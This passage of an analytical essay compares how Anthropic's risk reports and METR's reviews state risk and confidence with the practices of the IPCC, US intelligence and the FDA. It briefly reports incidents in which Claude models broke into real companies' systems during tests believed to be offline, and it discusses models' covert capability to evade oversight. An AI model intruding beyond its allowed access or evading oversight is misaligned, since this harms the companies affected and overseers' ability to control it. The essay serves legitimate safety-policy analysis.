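Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence. But since the model's release, METR's own evaluations had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. METR had reached a similarly split judgment in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model.

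Anthropic and METR both called the risk "very low" but disagreed about whether the report had established that. Anthropic could have written that the risk was very low but that its confidence was limited, because its tests were no longer informative and it was relying on the opinions of 16 employees. Readers would then have seen the weakness alongside the conclusion in February, three months before METR's review.

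Some of the evidence that persuaded METR, such as a lack of public reports, is informative only when many people use the model. Anthropic's August report covers a model that only its employees use, which it calls Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, an earlier top model, and had not been through the full set of pre-release tests.

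METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options and different framing, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning. It also published an updated review reflecting changes it expected Anthropic to make, but advised readers to consult the original.

### The August change from "very low" to "low"

In February, the verdict was stronger than the evidence for it. In August, Anthropic did the reverse with misalignment, choosing a higher rating than its arguments seemed to require.

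The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report states its eight main claims in terms of likelihood. One concerns "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", which roughly means a dangerous flaw that appears across many situations and that the company has no particular reason to suspect. Anthropic considers this "very unlikely" overall. It rates the flaw "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and gives the same rating based on tests of the finished models. Based on experiments with deliberately bad training, it rates the flaw "somewhat unlikely", as it does based on the actual training process.

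Four weaker findings can together justify "very unlikely" if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts from even odds, two "unlikely" findings each multiply the odds by 1/4, and two "somewhat unlikely" findings each multiply them by 1/2. The odds fall to 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all four findings are worthless for the same reason, which would leave the odds even. The probability then more than quadruples, to about 6.4% (0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 50%).

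The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight on purpose. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. That is a useful statement of what would change the company's mind. Anthropic also ranks some of its claims by confidence. It is less sure about flaws that appear only in special circumstances than about pervasive ones, which testers would have more chances to see.

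In the report, as quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and attributed the higher rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". In those incidents, Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests that Anthropic had believed were offline.

The rating now depends on two things at once:

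| Estimated harm | Evidence | Rating when doubt can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Strong | "Very low" |
| Very low | Weak | "Low" |
| Low | Strong | "Low" |

Someone who sees only the word "low" can't tell the second row from the third, though the second calls for better evidence and the third for better safeguards. If Anthropic returns to "very low" in its next report, the models may have become safer, or the company may have become more sure of them. Anthropic explained the August change in its text, but others tend to leave out such explanations when they summarize a rating. Axios, for example, put "Anthropic sees AI risks rising" in its headline.

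Anthropic has a reasonable defense. If an argument may be unsound, the risk estimate itself should often go up, as developer B's rose from 1% to 1.9% because of a 10% chance that its tests were bad. On that view, "low" was Anthropic's best estimate after taking everything into account. But if so, the company should have presented "low" as its estimate and stated separately how well supported it was.

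Mowshowitz also thinks "low" was the right rating, partly because Anthropic, in another of the eight claims, rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as sabotage by an insider, as "low". The overall risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it could not have been "very low" even without the extra doubt. This objection is correct if Anthropic means the same thing by "low" in both places.

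The single word also left out a disagreement among Anthropic's staff. The company had its model Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal documents, then published the result. According to that review, the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The review also described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic accepted its criticisms as fair. The review provides little independent evidence, since it took only 24 minutes and a Claude model was assessing Claude models. Still, readers would want to know that well-informed people disagreed, and a confidence statement would be a natural place to mention it.

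Later events supported the caution. In September, Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its first search had missed a fourth break-in, which it found in August while preparing transcripts for METR. A much wider search then found no others of similar or worse severity.

The August rating for automated research, also "low", is much easier to interpret because Anthropic separately stated that its confidence had dropped and explained why. Anthropic, as quoted by Axios, said its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

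In February, Anthropic rated the risk from biological and chemical weapons as "very low". It later discovered that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's review of these exchanges found no clearly concerning misuse, and the company thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. But the discovery made it think other unknown problems were more likely, and it now rates the February risk as "low".

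A confidence statement in February would probably not have warned anyone about this. Anthropic has acknowledged that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". People can't lower their confidence to account for a specific problem they haven't thought of, but they can allow for surprises in general, as Anthropic did for misalignment in August.

### What METR made of the August report

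METR reviewed two sections of the August report that autumn and had very different access for each. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. The reviewers state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they kept all their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

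METR also saw extensive private data for the section on automated research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR was free to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

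It is hard to say what should follow from METR's finding of "plausible" when a threshold allows only a yes or a no. If Anthropic must take precautions unless it can rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, the finding is enough to require them. If Anthropic need only act once a crossing is more likely than not, the finding may not require any precautions.

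## How does the IPCC state confidence, and do authors and readers use it as intended?

Frontier AI developers choose their own words for risk and uncertainty, whereas the IPCC has tried since 2000 to get hundreds of climate scientists to use the same terms. The scientists rate the support for a finding on one scale and the probability of an outcome on another. Authors now use these terms routinely, but they disagree about how the two scales fit together, and readers often interpret the terms differently than the IPCC intended.

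### Rating the evidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current rules. Author teams rate the evidence for a finding as "limited", "medium" or "robust", depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Several consistent, independent lines of good evidence count the most.

The team then rates agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) describes agreement as the proportion of lines of evidence that support the same conclusion. The guidance note contains little on how to judge agreement.

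Finally, the authors combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. There is no formula. Confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but two teams can give the same pair of ratings different levels. In some cases they should not give a level at all:

| Evidence and agreement | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Robust evidence and high agreement | A confidence level or a probability |
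| Only one of the two | A confidence level or a probability if possible, otherwise just the two ratings |
| Limited evidence and low agreement | Just the two ratings |

Some pairs, such as medium evidence with medium agreement, fit none of these rows, so authors have to use their own judgment.

Authors must also write a "traceable account" of the evidence and agreement behind each key finding. Groups tend to converge on a view and then become too sure of it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a personal assessment before the discussion.

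### Putting numbers on words

The likelihood scale is for outcomes whose probability the authors can estimate, whether from statistics, models or expert opinion.

| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (optional) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (optional) | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
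| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97% chance is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely". Authors who know enough to give a narrower range or a full probability distribution should do that instead.

Authors should state the probability of an event only when their confidence is "high" or "very high", and they then don't need to mention their confidence. A likelihood term on its own therefore implies that the evidence is strong. Authors who know less should be less precise, perhaps giving only the direction or order of magnitude of a change. For something poorly understood or impossible to measure, they should report only evidence and agreement.

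The rule for medium confidence is less clear. Authors may leave out the confidence level only when it is high or very high. This seems to imply that they can give a likelihood with medium confidence if they state the confidence level, and in practice they do.

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation is a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north. IPCC authors judged it "very unlikely" that the circulation would collapse or change abruptly this century "for the scenarios considered (high confidence)". "Very unlikely" means a chance of 0 to 10%. "High confidence" means that the authors thought this claim was well supported, and the scenarios are the future paths they had looked at. The 0 to 10% range includes both 9% and one in ten thousand, which a government planning for a collapse would treat very differently.

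### The 2010 revision and what came after

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the IPCC's language, says that each group could choose among several ways of expressing uncertainty for the 2007 Fourth Assessment Report. That report also contained some embarrassing errors. According to Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014), the most notable was the statement that Himalayan glaciers might disappear by 2035, which should have read 2350.

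In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It recommended that all three working groups adopt the scale of evidence and agreement that the third group already used. Mastrandrea and colleagues made that scale the first step of the new system and kept the confidence and likelihood scales. They also removed the numbers from the confidence levels. In 2007, "high confidence" had meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being right, which made it hard to distinguish from a likelihood. Authors now must not treat confidence as a probability.

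The IPCC kept its 2010 guidance note for the Sixth Assessment Report to stay consistent with the Fifth. The Sixth was the first major report in over 20 years for which the IPCC did not update the guidance beforehand. It has since begun work on the Seventh.

The IPCC's use of uncertainty terms changed without a change in its rules. In 2007, the summaries for policymakers averaged 4.3 of these terms per page. Two special reports in 2019, one on land and one on oceans and ice, had about 11 per page. More than nine in ten of the terms in the 2019 reports were confidence levels, partly because much of the evidence in these fields isn't numerical.

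Governments approve each summary sentence by sentence, and some have learned to use the IPCC's official terms to dispute the wording. *Uncertainty* recounts that at the 2021 session, Saudi Arabia's delegates objected that "dominant" was not an official term and repeatedly asked for numbers, which slowed the proceedings. Germany, by contrast, asked why one "virtually certain" claim was not stated as fact. A standard scale for AI risk would probably lead to similar disputes between company lawyers and regulators.

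### How authors use the scales

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted 1,979 confidence levels and 1,212 likelihood terms in the physical science volume of the Fifth Assessment Report. The average confidence level was close to "medium" in both the chapters and the summaries. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence levels were medium or lower. The researchers call this tone "remarkably conservative", given the overwhelming scientific agreement that humans are changing the climate.

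The count is weaker evidence of excessive caution than it looks. Authors may state findings backed by overwhelming evidence as facts, without a confidence qualifier, and the count leaves those findings out. The average also gives a claim about one region's rainfall as much weight as a claim about the whole planet. A regulator who averaged the confidence levels in a developer's risk report would face the same problems.

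The choice of which findings to summarize is a more serious problem. In the IPCC's three special reports of 2018 and 2019, low confidence ratings were fairly common in the chapters but nearly absent from the summaries, which far more people read. Authors explained in interviews that space was short and that governments wanted to hear what scientists knew. The 2010 guidance encourages this by reserving low-confidence findings for "areas of major concern". That may suit a climate summary, but in a report about possible catastrophes, the poorly supported claims are often the ones a regulator most needs to see.

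Some authors also wrote their sections first, waited to learn which findings would go into the summary, and then added confidence levels to those findings.

In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed scientists contributing to the Sixth Assessment cycle. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance on confidence "always" or "very frequently", compared with about half of social scientists, life scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered this question, so the 81% is rough. Some respondents thought the scales suited physics better than the study of human choices.

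The researchers also asked the scientists what confidence level they would give to various combinations of evidence and agreement. Under the guidance, the weakest combination should get no confidence level, but only 12% of the scientists declined to give it one.

In another part of the survey, the scientists translated combinations such as "likely" with "medium confidence" into a range of probabilities. Kause and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it fell inside the official range:

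| Combination | Share of answers inside the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

At best, half of these IPCC experts' answers matched the IPCC's own table, and fewer matched at medium confidence than at high confidence. When confidence was medium, the scientists gave wider ranges and moved them toward 50%. The official meaning of "likely" does not change with confidence, although their approach is a reasonable way to treat weak evidence. If readers of AI risk reports behave similarly, they will take "very unlikely, medium confidence" to mean a larger risk than "very unlikely, high confidence".

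### What is the confidence about?

Kause and colleagues report that, in earlier interviews, some IPCC authors treated the two scales as interchangeable. To them, "very likely" and "very high confidence" express about the same trust in a finding, and the choice of term depends on whether the finding is quantitative. Others saw confidence as a separate judgment about the quality of a likelihood estimate. On this view, a 95% probability from a climate model could deserve little confidence because the model is crude.

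The second view fits the purpose of having two scales better, but it leads to a puzzle. In 2013 the IPCC published three findings about climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide:

| Eventual warming | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1°C | Extremely unlikely (0–5%) | High |
| 1.5 to 4.5°C | Likely (66–100%) | High |
| Above 6°C | Very unlikely (0–10%) | Medium |

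IPCC authors had high confidence that there is at least a 66% chance of warming between 1.5 and 4.5°C. This implies that the chance of warming above 6°C is at most 34%, so they should have high confidence in that limit too. Yet they reported only medium confidence about warming above 6°C.

The conflict goes away if confidence applies to the whole statement, including its range of probabilities. Authors can then have high confidence that the chance is below about a third and medium confidence that it is below a tenth. Kause and colleagues discuss a similar 2018 proposal, in which wider ranges warrant more confidence because they are more likely to contain the true value.

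Under this proposal, however, a developer could state higher confidence without running any new tests, by making a vaguer claim. For example, a developer might have high confidence that a risk is below 10%, medium confidence that it is below 1%, and low confidence that it is below 0.1%. If the acceptable limit is 1%, the regulator needs to know that confidence is medium at that limit, but a rule that only required developers to state a confidence level would let the developer report "high".

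Another difficulty, according to Dethier, is that the likelihood terms don't all measure the same thing. Some come from classical statistics and others from Bayesian statistics, which combines prior assumptions with evidence to calculate how probable a claim is. The IPCC sometimes mixes the two in one finding. For example, three studies, at least one classical and at least one Bayesian, gave 90% intervals of 0.89–1.17°C, 0.92–1.30°C and 0.94–1.22°C for the warming that humans had caused by 2010–2019. The IPCC chose 0.8–1.3°C, which covers all three, and called it the "likely" range.

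Dethier concludes that a likelihood term indicates only how well the evidence supports a claim, as measured by the best available method. This lets readers compare very different studies, but makes it harder to know what to do about the result.

In this example, the IPCC applied "likely", which requires a probability of only 66%, to a range wider than any of the three 90% intervals. Its authors seem to have allowed for errors that the intervals left out. As with Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low", a reader who sees only the final word can't tell how large that allowance was.

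### How readers understand the words

People who each use "likely" consistently can still mean different things by it. In their earlier review of research on uncertainty, van der Bles and colleagues give the example of one person who uses it for a chance of at least 50% and another who uses it for at least 75%.

Budescu and colleagues began testing the IPCC's terms in 2009. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the EU's food safety agency, summarizes their experiments. The numbers readers assigned to the terms matched the IPCC's table poorly, and showing readers the table helped only slightly. Readers' numbers for different terms overlapped heavily and sometimes put the terms in the wrong order.

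The 2014 study was much larger. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* reports that 25 groups of laypeople in 24 countries, speaking 17 languages, read eight sentences from the 2007 report, each containing "likely", "very likely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the authors meant, and their answers were closer to 50% than the authors intended.

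That error exaggerates the danger of an unlikely catastrophe. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of 10% or less, so someone who reads it as 20% has at least doubled the risk. The same reader would underestimate the probability of a harm that a developer called "very likely".

A simple remedy is to print the range beside the word every time, as in "very unlikely (0–10%)". Kause and colleagues recommend this, citing Budescu's work as a reason to expect less disagreement among readers and less drift toward 50%. Many organizations still prefer words alone. According to *Verbal probabilities*, people often see words as a way to avoid false precision.

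Printing numbers does not help if readers can't tell which claim a label belongs to. Future Earth, a research network, found an example in the IPCC's 2014 report on impacts. One sentence states that the warming needed to trigger climate tipping points is uncertain but the risk of crossing them rises with temperature, and ends with "(medium confidence)". The label could apply to the second claim or to both.

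### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Developers may fear that readers will trust them less if they admit doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third group read instead that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

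Average trust in the number was 4.52 with no stated uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Only the vague sentence made a statistically significant difference. It also lowered trust in the people who wrote the report, from 4.55 to 4.19, while the range had no such effect.

Van der Bles and colleagues pooled all four experiments and found that a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the vague sentence reduced it by 0.55. They then ran a test with 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw the same figure with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range thought the number was less certain, but their trust in it and in the statisticians was not measurably lower.

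Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found a similar pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries. They used an estimate that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 with COVID-19 needed hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. Including the range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not lower trust in its source.

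This is encouraging for uncertainty intervals but less relevant to confidence levels, which describe the evidence, not the number. "Low confidence" is also rather vague, like the sentence that had the negative effect.

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing a confidence level in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*. In two experiments, they showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection prevents COVID-19. People who were told that the quality of the evidence was "low" trusted the information a quarter of a standard deviation less than people who were told nothing about its quality, and they thought eye protection was less effective.

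Readers are right to trust an estimate less if the evidence behind it is poor. But a developer that admits its evidence is weak may lose trust that a competitor keeps by saying nothing, which is an argument for requiring all developers to state their confidence.

### US intelligence analysts keep the two apart

Intelligence analysts work in conditions more like those of AI evaluators. Their evidence is often thin and secret, and the subject may be trying to deceive them. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), directive ICD 203, analysts at US agencies should explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. The directive is still on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*.

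IPCC authors often put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, which ICD 203 forbids US intelligence analysts to do. An analyst might write that an invasion is likely, then say in a separate sentence that they have moderate confidence in that judgment, and why.

The two organizations also attach different numbers to the same words:

| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
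| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest term on the scale | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") | 1–5% ("almost no chance") |

An event with a 15% chance is "unlikely" to a climate scientist and "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst. AI developers who borrowed their vocabulary from different fields would also use different words for the same probability.

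A review by the National Intelligence University (2024), which covers events up to April 2019, explains the origin of the American rule in ICD 203. The flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction contained confidence levels that nobody had defined. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring checks on whether agencies expressed uncertainty properly. By 2013, senior officials were complaining that the confidence statements confused them, so the intelligence leadership ordered analysts on some major products to state likelihood and confidence separately, and the ICD 203 rule followed.

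Separate sentences did not end the confusion. ICD 203 does not define high, moderate or low confidence, and agencies made up their own definitions. All of them put the quality of sources first, but some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. According to the National Intelligence University, most reports appeared to default to "moderate", which would make the rating much less informative to readers.

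The review also gives an example of a combination that makes no sense, in which analysts say a country will "almost certainly" invade its neighbor tomorrow but have low confidence in that judgment. Such poor evidence can't justify near certainty. The same problem can arise when a developer reports a tiny risk with low confidence, since a tiny risk means the harm almost certainly won't happen. The two can go together if the small number is based on something other than the weak evidence, such as a long record of similar events. A new kind of AI model may have no such record, so a regulator should ask where the number came from.

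### What carries over to AI

The traceable account would be the easiest part of the IPCC's system for AI developers to adopt. For each main claim, a developer could describe its evidence, how good that evidence is and where it conflicts. Readers could then challenge the confidence level without guessing at the reasons for it. Asking staff for separate written estimates before they discuss a risk would also take little effort, and it would have given Anthropic a record of the disagreement over its August rating.

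The IPCC's lowest likelihood term, "exceptionally unlikely," covers everything from zero to 1%, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe would get the same label as a one-in-a-billion chance. A scale for AI would need several steps below 1%, or plain numbers, and a rule for risks that nobody can put a number on. Under the IPCC's rules, a developer without strong evidence shouldn't call a catastrophe "very unlikely."

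Agreement is harder to apply to AI developers. IPCC authors assess a large published literature, in which separate research groups have often studied the same question with different methods. A developer relies heavily on its own tests of its own model, which may all share the same flaw. Agreement would mean little unless some of the evidence came from outside evaluators with enough access to reach a different answer.

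Most IPCC authors are researchers who volunteer their time to judge other people's work, and they have no sales to lose if they rate a finding "low confidence". Even so, they leave most of their low-confidence findings out of the summaries. A developer under regulation has much stronger reasons to leave such findings out, so a regulator that borrowed the IPCC's scales would also have to decide for itself which claims need a rating.

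## What does the FDA's experience show about grading evidence?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges evidence from companies that stand to make a lot of money if it says yes, so it resembles an AI regulator much more than the IPCC does. But the FDA has no single scale for grading evidence. It sets a minimum standard of evidence for new drugs, and it accepts more doubt about some urgently needed ones if their makers run further trials. It once ranked health claims on food from A to D, but consumers misread the letters in experiments, and it later dropped the ranking.

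### How much evidence a new drug needs

The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works before the FDA can approve it. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft FDA guide for drug companies, gives the legal definition. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" and allow qualified experts to "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its label claims.

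Under FDA regulations, such a trial needs a suitable comparison group, a fair way to decide who gets the drug (usually random assignment), protections against bias, a reliable measure of how patients respond, and a sound analysis. The company should choose its main analysis before it sees the results. Even a well-designed trial may not count if it is run badly. One of the FDA's examples is a trial in which so many patients drop out that the missing results could seriously bias the outcome.

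For a long time the FDA generally interpreted the law as requiring two trials. In 1997 Congress confirmed that one trial could be enough if the company also had "confirmatory evidence", such as the drug's success against a closely related disease.

One reason to require two trials is that a useless drug is much less likely to pass both by luck. At the usual statistical threshold, its chance of passing is 2.5% with one trial and about 0.06% with two, as Prasad and Makary point out in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026).

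Makary and Prasad argued for one trial anyway. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its center for biological products, so in their February article they were also announcing the agency's new default of one sound trial with confirmatory evidence. They wrote that companies now learn so much about how a drug works before the main trial that a second trial is no longer routinely needed to address the old worry about testing inert substances.

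The strength of that argument depends on how many of the drugs that reach a trial actually work. The table assumes that each trial detects 90% of the drugs that do:

| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless share of drugs that pass one trial | Useless share of drugs that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% | less than 0.1% |

Passing one trial is fairly convincing evidence that a drug works when half the candidates do. When only a tenth of candidates work, one in five drugs that pass is ineffective, unless the confirmatory evidence rules some of them out. Under the FDA's draft, the agency may therefore want the single trial to meet a stricter threshold if the drug seemed unlikely to work beforehand.

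The last column also assumes that errors in the two trials are independent. Two trials with the same design share any flaw in it, so the FDA considers two trials with different designs potentially more persuasive. Developer B's ten thousand trials had the same weakness because they were all of one kind.

The FDA moved in stages toward accepting a single trial. In September 2025 it offered that option to makers of drugs for certain very rare genetic diseases. Prasad and Makary's article came next, followed by the revised draft guide in June 2026. The FDA took comments on the draft until September 22, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. The agency can still ask for two trials, for example when a drug's mechanism is vague or the trial has some weakness.

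Practice had already changed by then. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of supporting studies was one from 2017 onward. Former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy, according to *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). In September, the leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", Clinical Supply Leader reports.

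The statute kept the words "substantial evidence," but the amount of evidence usually needed to satisfy them shrank. If a law required AI developers to have "strong evidence" for their risk estimates, the meaning of that phrase could drift similarly unless someone wrote down what counts.

### Doubts and conclusions side by side

A drug that works may still be too dangerous to sell, so the FDA also weighs benefits against risks. Since 2012 the law has required it to do this in a structured way. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) contains the table that its reviewers fill in. Here it is for an invented drug:

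| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | Half of patients die within five years; nobody can predict which | The disease is serious |
| Current treatment options | One drug slows the disease, but a third of patients can't tolerate it | Many patients need an alternative |
| Benefit | One trial of 400 people found slower decline, but lasted only a year | The benefit is real; it may not last |
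| Risk and risk management | 2% had liver damage; the trial was too small to detect rarer harms | Acceptable with monthly blood tests |

A final box contains an overall conclusion based on the rows. The framework has no grades. According to FDA slides on the framework, the agency chose words because it regards the judgment as "a qualitative exercise grounded in the quantification of various data".

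Readers can match each doubt in this table to a conclusion, which they could not do with Anthropic's single "low" for misalignment. The FDA's reviewers also record what they don't know about the disease and existing treatments, and these gaps affect the decision as much as doubts about the drug do.

The FDA accepts more uncertainty about a drug for a deadly disease that has no treatment than about one for a mild condition that has several treatments. The more dangerous a drug is, the larger and more certain its benefit may have to be.

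### Approving first and confirming later

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases before anyone has shown that they help patients live longer or feel better. The company can instead show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for those benefits. Tumor shrinkage is a common one in cancer trials.

The company still has to meet the legal minimum of substantial evidence, but the surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. Most of the extra doubt is therefore about the link between the measurement and the patient's health. In return, the FDA can require confirmatory trials after approval.

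This can work very well. The FDA approved the leukemia drug imatinib in 2001 based on patients' blood counts, and Prasad and Makary note that the fall in deaths later appeared in national cancer statistics.

Accelerated approval can also go badly. In 2011 the FDA granted it to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019 a much larger trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

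Confirmatory trials have often been late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general, reviewed the 278 accelerated approvals since 1992. Of those, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its planned completion date. A few were more than five years late.

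Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 for at least five years:

| Outcome | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 (63%) |
| Withdrawn | 10 (22%) |
| Still unresolved | 7 (15%) |

Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. So the FDA converted at least nine without such proof, sometimes because of further results on surrogates.

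Companies had little reason to hurry, since they could sell the drug in the meantime and a failed trial could end the sales. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Congress also required companies to report on their progress every six months, and gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently.

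The new powers apply only to drugs that the FDA labels as provisional. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of two decades of adult cancer approvals. Most were regular approvals that extended existing drugs to new uses based on surrogate endpoints. Their evidence had the same kind of gap as that of provisional drugs, but they were not subject to the conditions of accelerated approval.

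### Letter grades for health claims

The FDA's attempt at a graded scale began with a lawsuit. Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw sold dietary supplements and wanted to claim health benefits for them, for example that omega-3 fatty acids may reduce the risk of heart disease. The FDA refused to allow the claims because they lacked "significant scientific agreement". In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment did not let the agency ban such claims without first considering whether a disclaimer could keep them from misleading people.

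In 2003 the FDA responded with an interim ranking. Claims with significant scientific agreement ranked A and needed no disclaimer. Claims ranked B, C or D had to carry disclaimers, which became more discouraging at each lower rank. The disclaimer for a B claim might state that the evidence was "not conclusive", and the one for a D claim that there was "little scientific evidence" for it. The letters were for officials and companies and did not appear on packages.

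FDA researchers expected shoppers to rate the science lower as the disclaimers on labels became stronger, according to the FDA task force's research plan. Two of them, Derby and Levy, tested this on 1,920 consumers using labels for four fictional foods. Some labels described the evidence in words and others gave it a letter grade.

According to a later FDA study's summary of the results, the words failed to convey the intended level of evidence. The letters helped people tell the levels apart, but consumers thought some claims with a "B" were better supported than the strongest claims, which had no grade.

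The International Food Information Council, an industry-supported group, ran its own web survey. According to Packaging World's *FTC criticizes health claims*, only 22% of consumers could put the disclaimers in the right order. Random guessing would put three disclaimers in the right order about 17% of the time.

People also mistook the grade for a judgment of the food. IDFA, a dairy industry group that opposed the four-level system, wrote that consumers applied the grade for the science to the product's "quality, healthfulness and safety". IDFA had an interest in the outcome, but independent researchers Berhaupt-Glickstein and Hallman (2017) also note in *Communicating scientific evidence in qualified health claims* that consumers misread these claims as evaluations of the whole product.

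A similar mistake about AI could be serious. If a developer reports a high risk of cyberattacks based on excellent evidence, and a summary puts "Evidence: A" beside the model's name, some readers will think the model is safe. Another developer might report a low risk and honestly grade its evidence "D", and readers could conclude that its model is the dangerous one. People who read risk reports for a living would make this mistake less often than shoppers, but the grades would soon appear in headlines and sales brochures.

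Developers may gain by keeping quiet about weak evidence, since Schneider and colleagues found that the label "low" reduced trust compared with no label. But silence may also hurt them. In Derby and Levy's experiment, the middling grade "B" made a claim look stronger than a better-supported claim without a grade. If only some AI companies graded their evidence, readers could overrate or underrate the evidence of the others.

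The FDA tried to fix its letter-grade scheme before dropping it. It planned a second experiment in which the strongest claims would get an "A", according to The Tan Sheet's *QHC study*. The new labels also named the FDA as the source of the grade, with the words "FDA says that the science behind this claim is" before the letter. In 2009 the agency replaced the interim ranking with guidance that has no letter grades.

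Weakly supported claims still carry disclaimers, but the disclaimers don't follow a simple scale. Berhaupt-Glickstein and Hallman examined 53 claims and found 36 formats for presenting the evidence.

### GRADE: separating certainty from size

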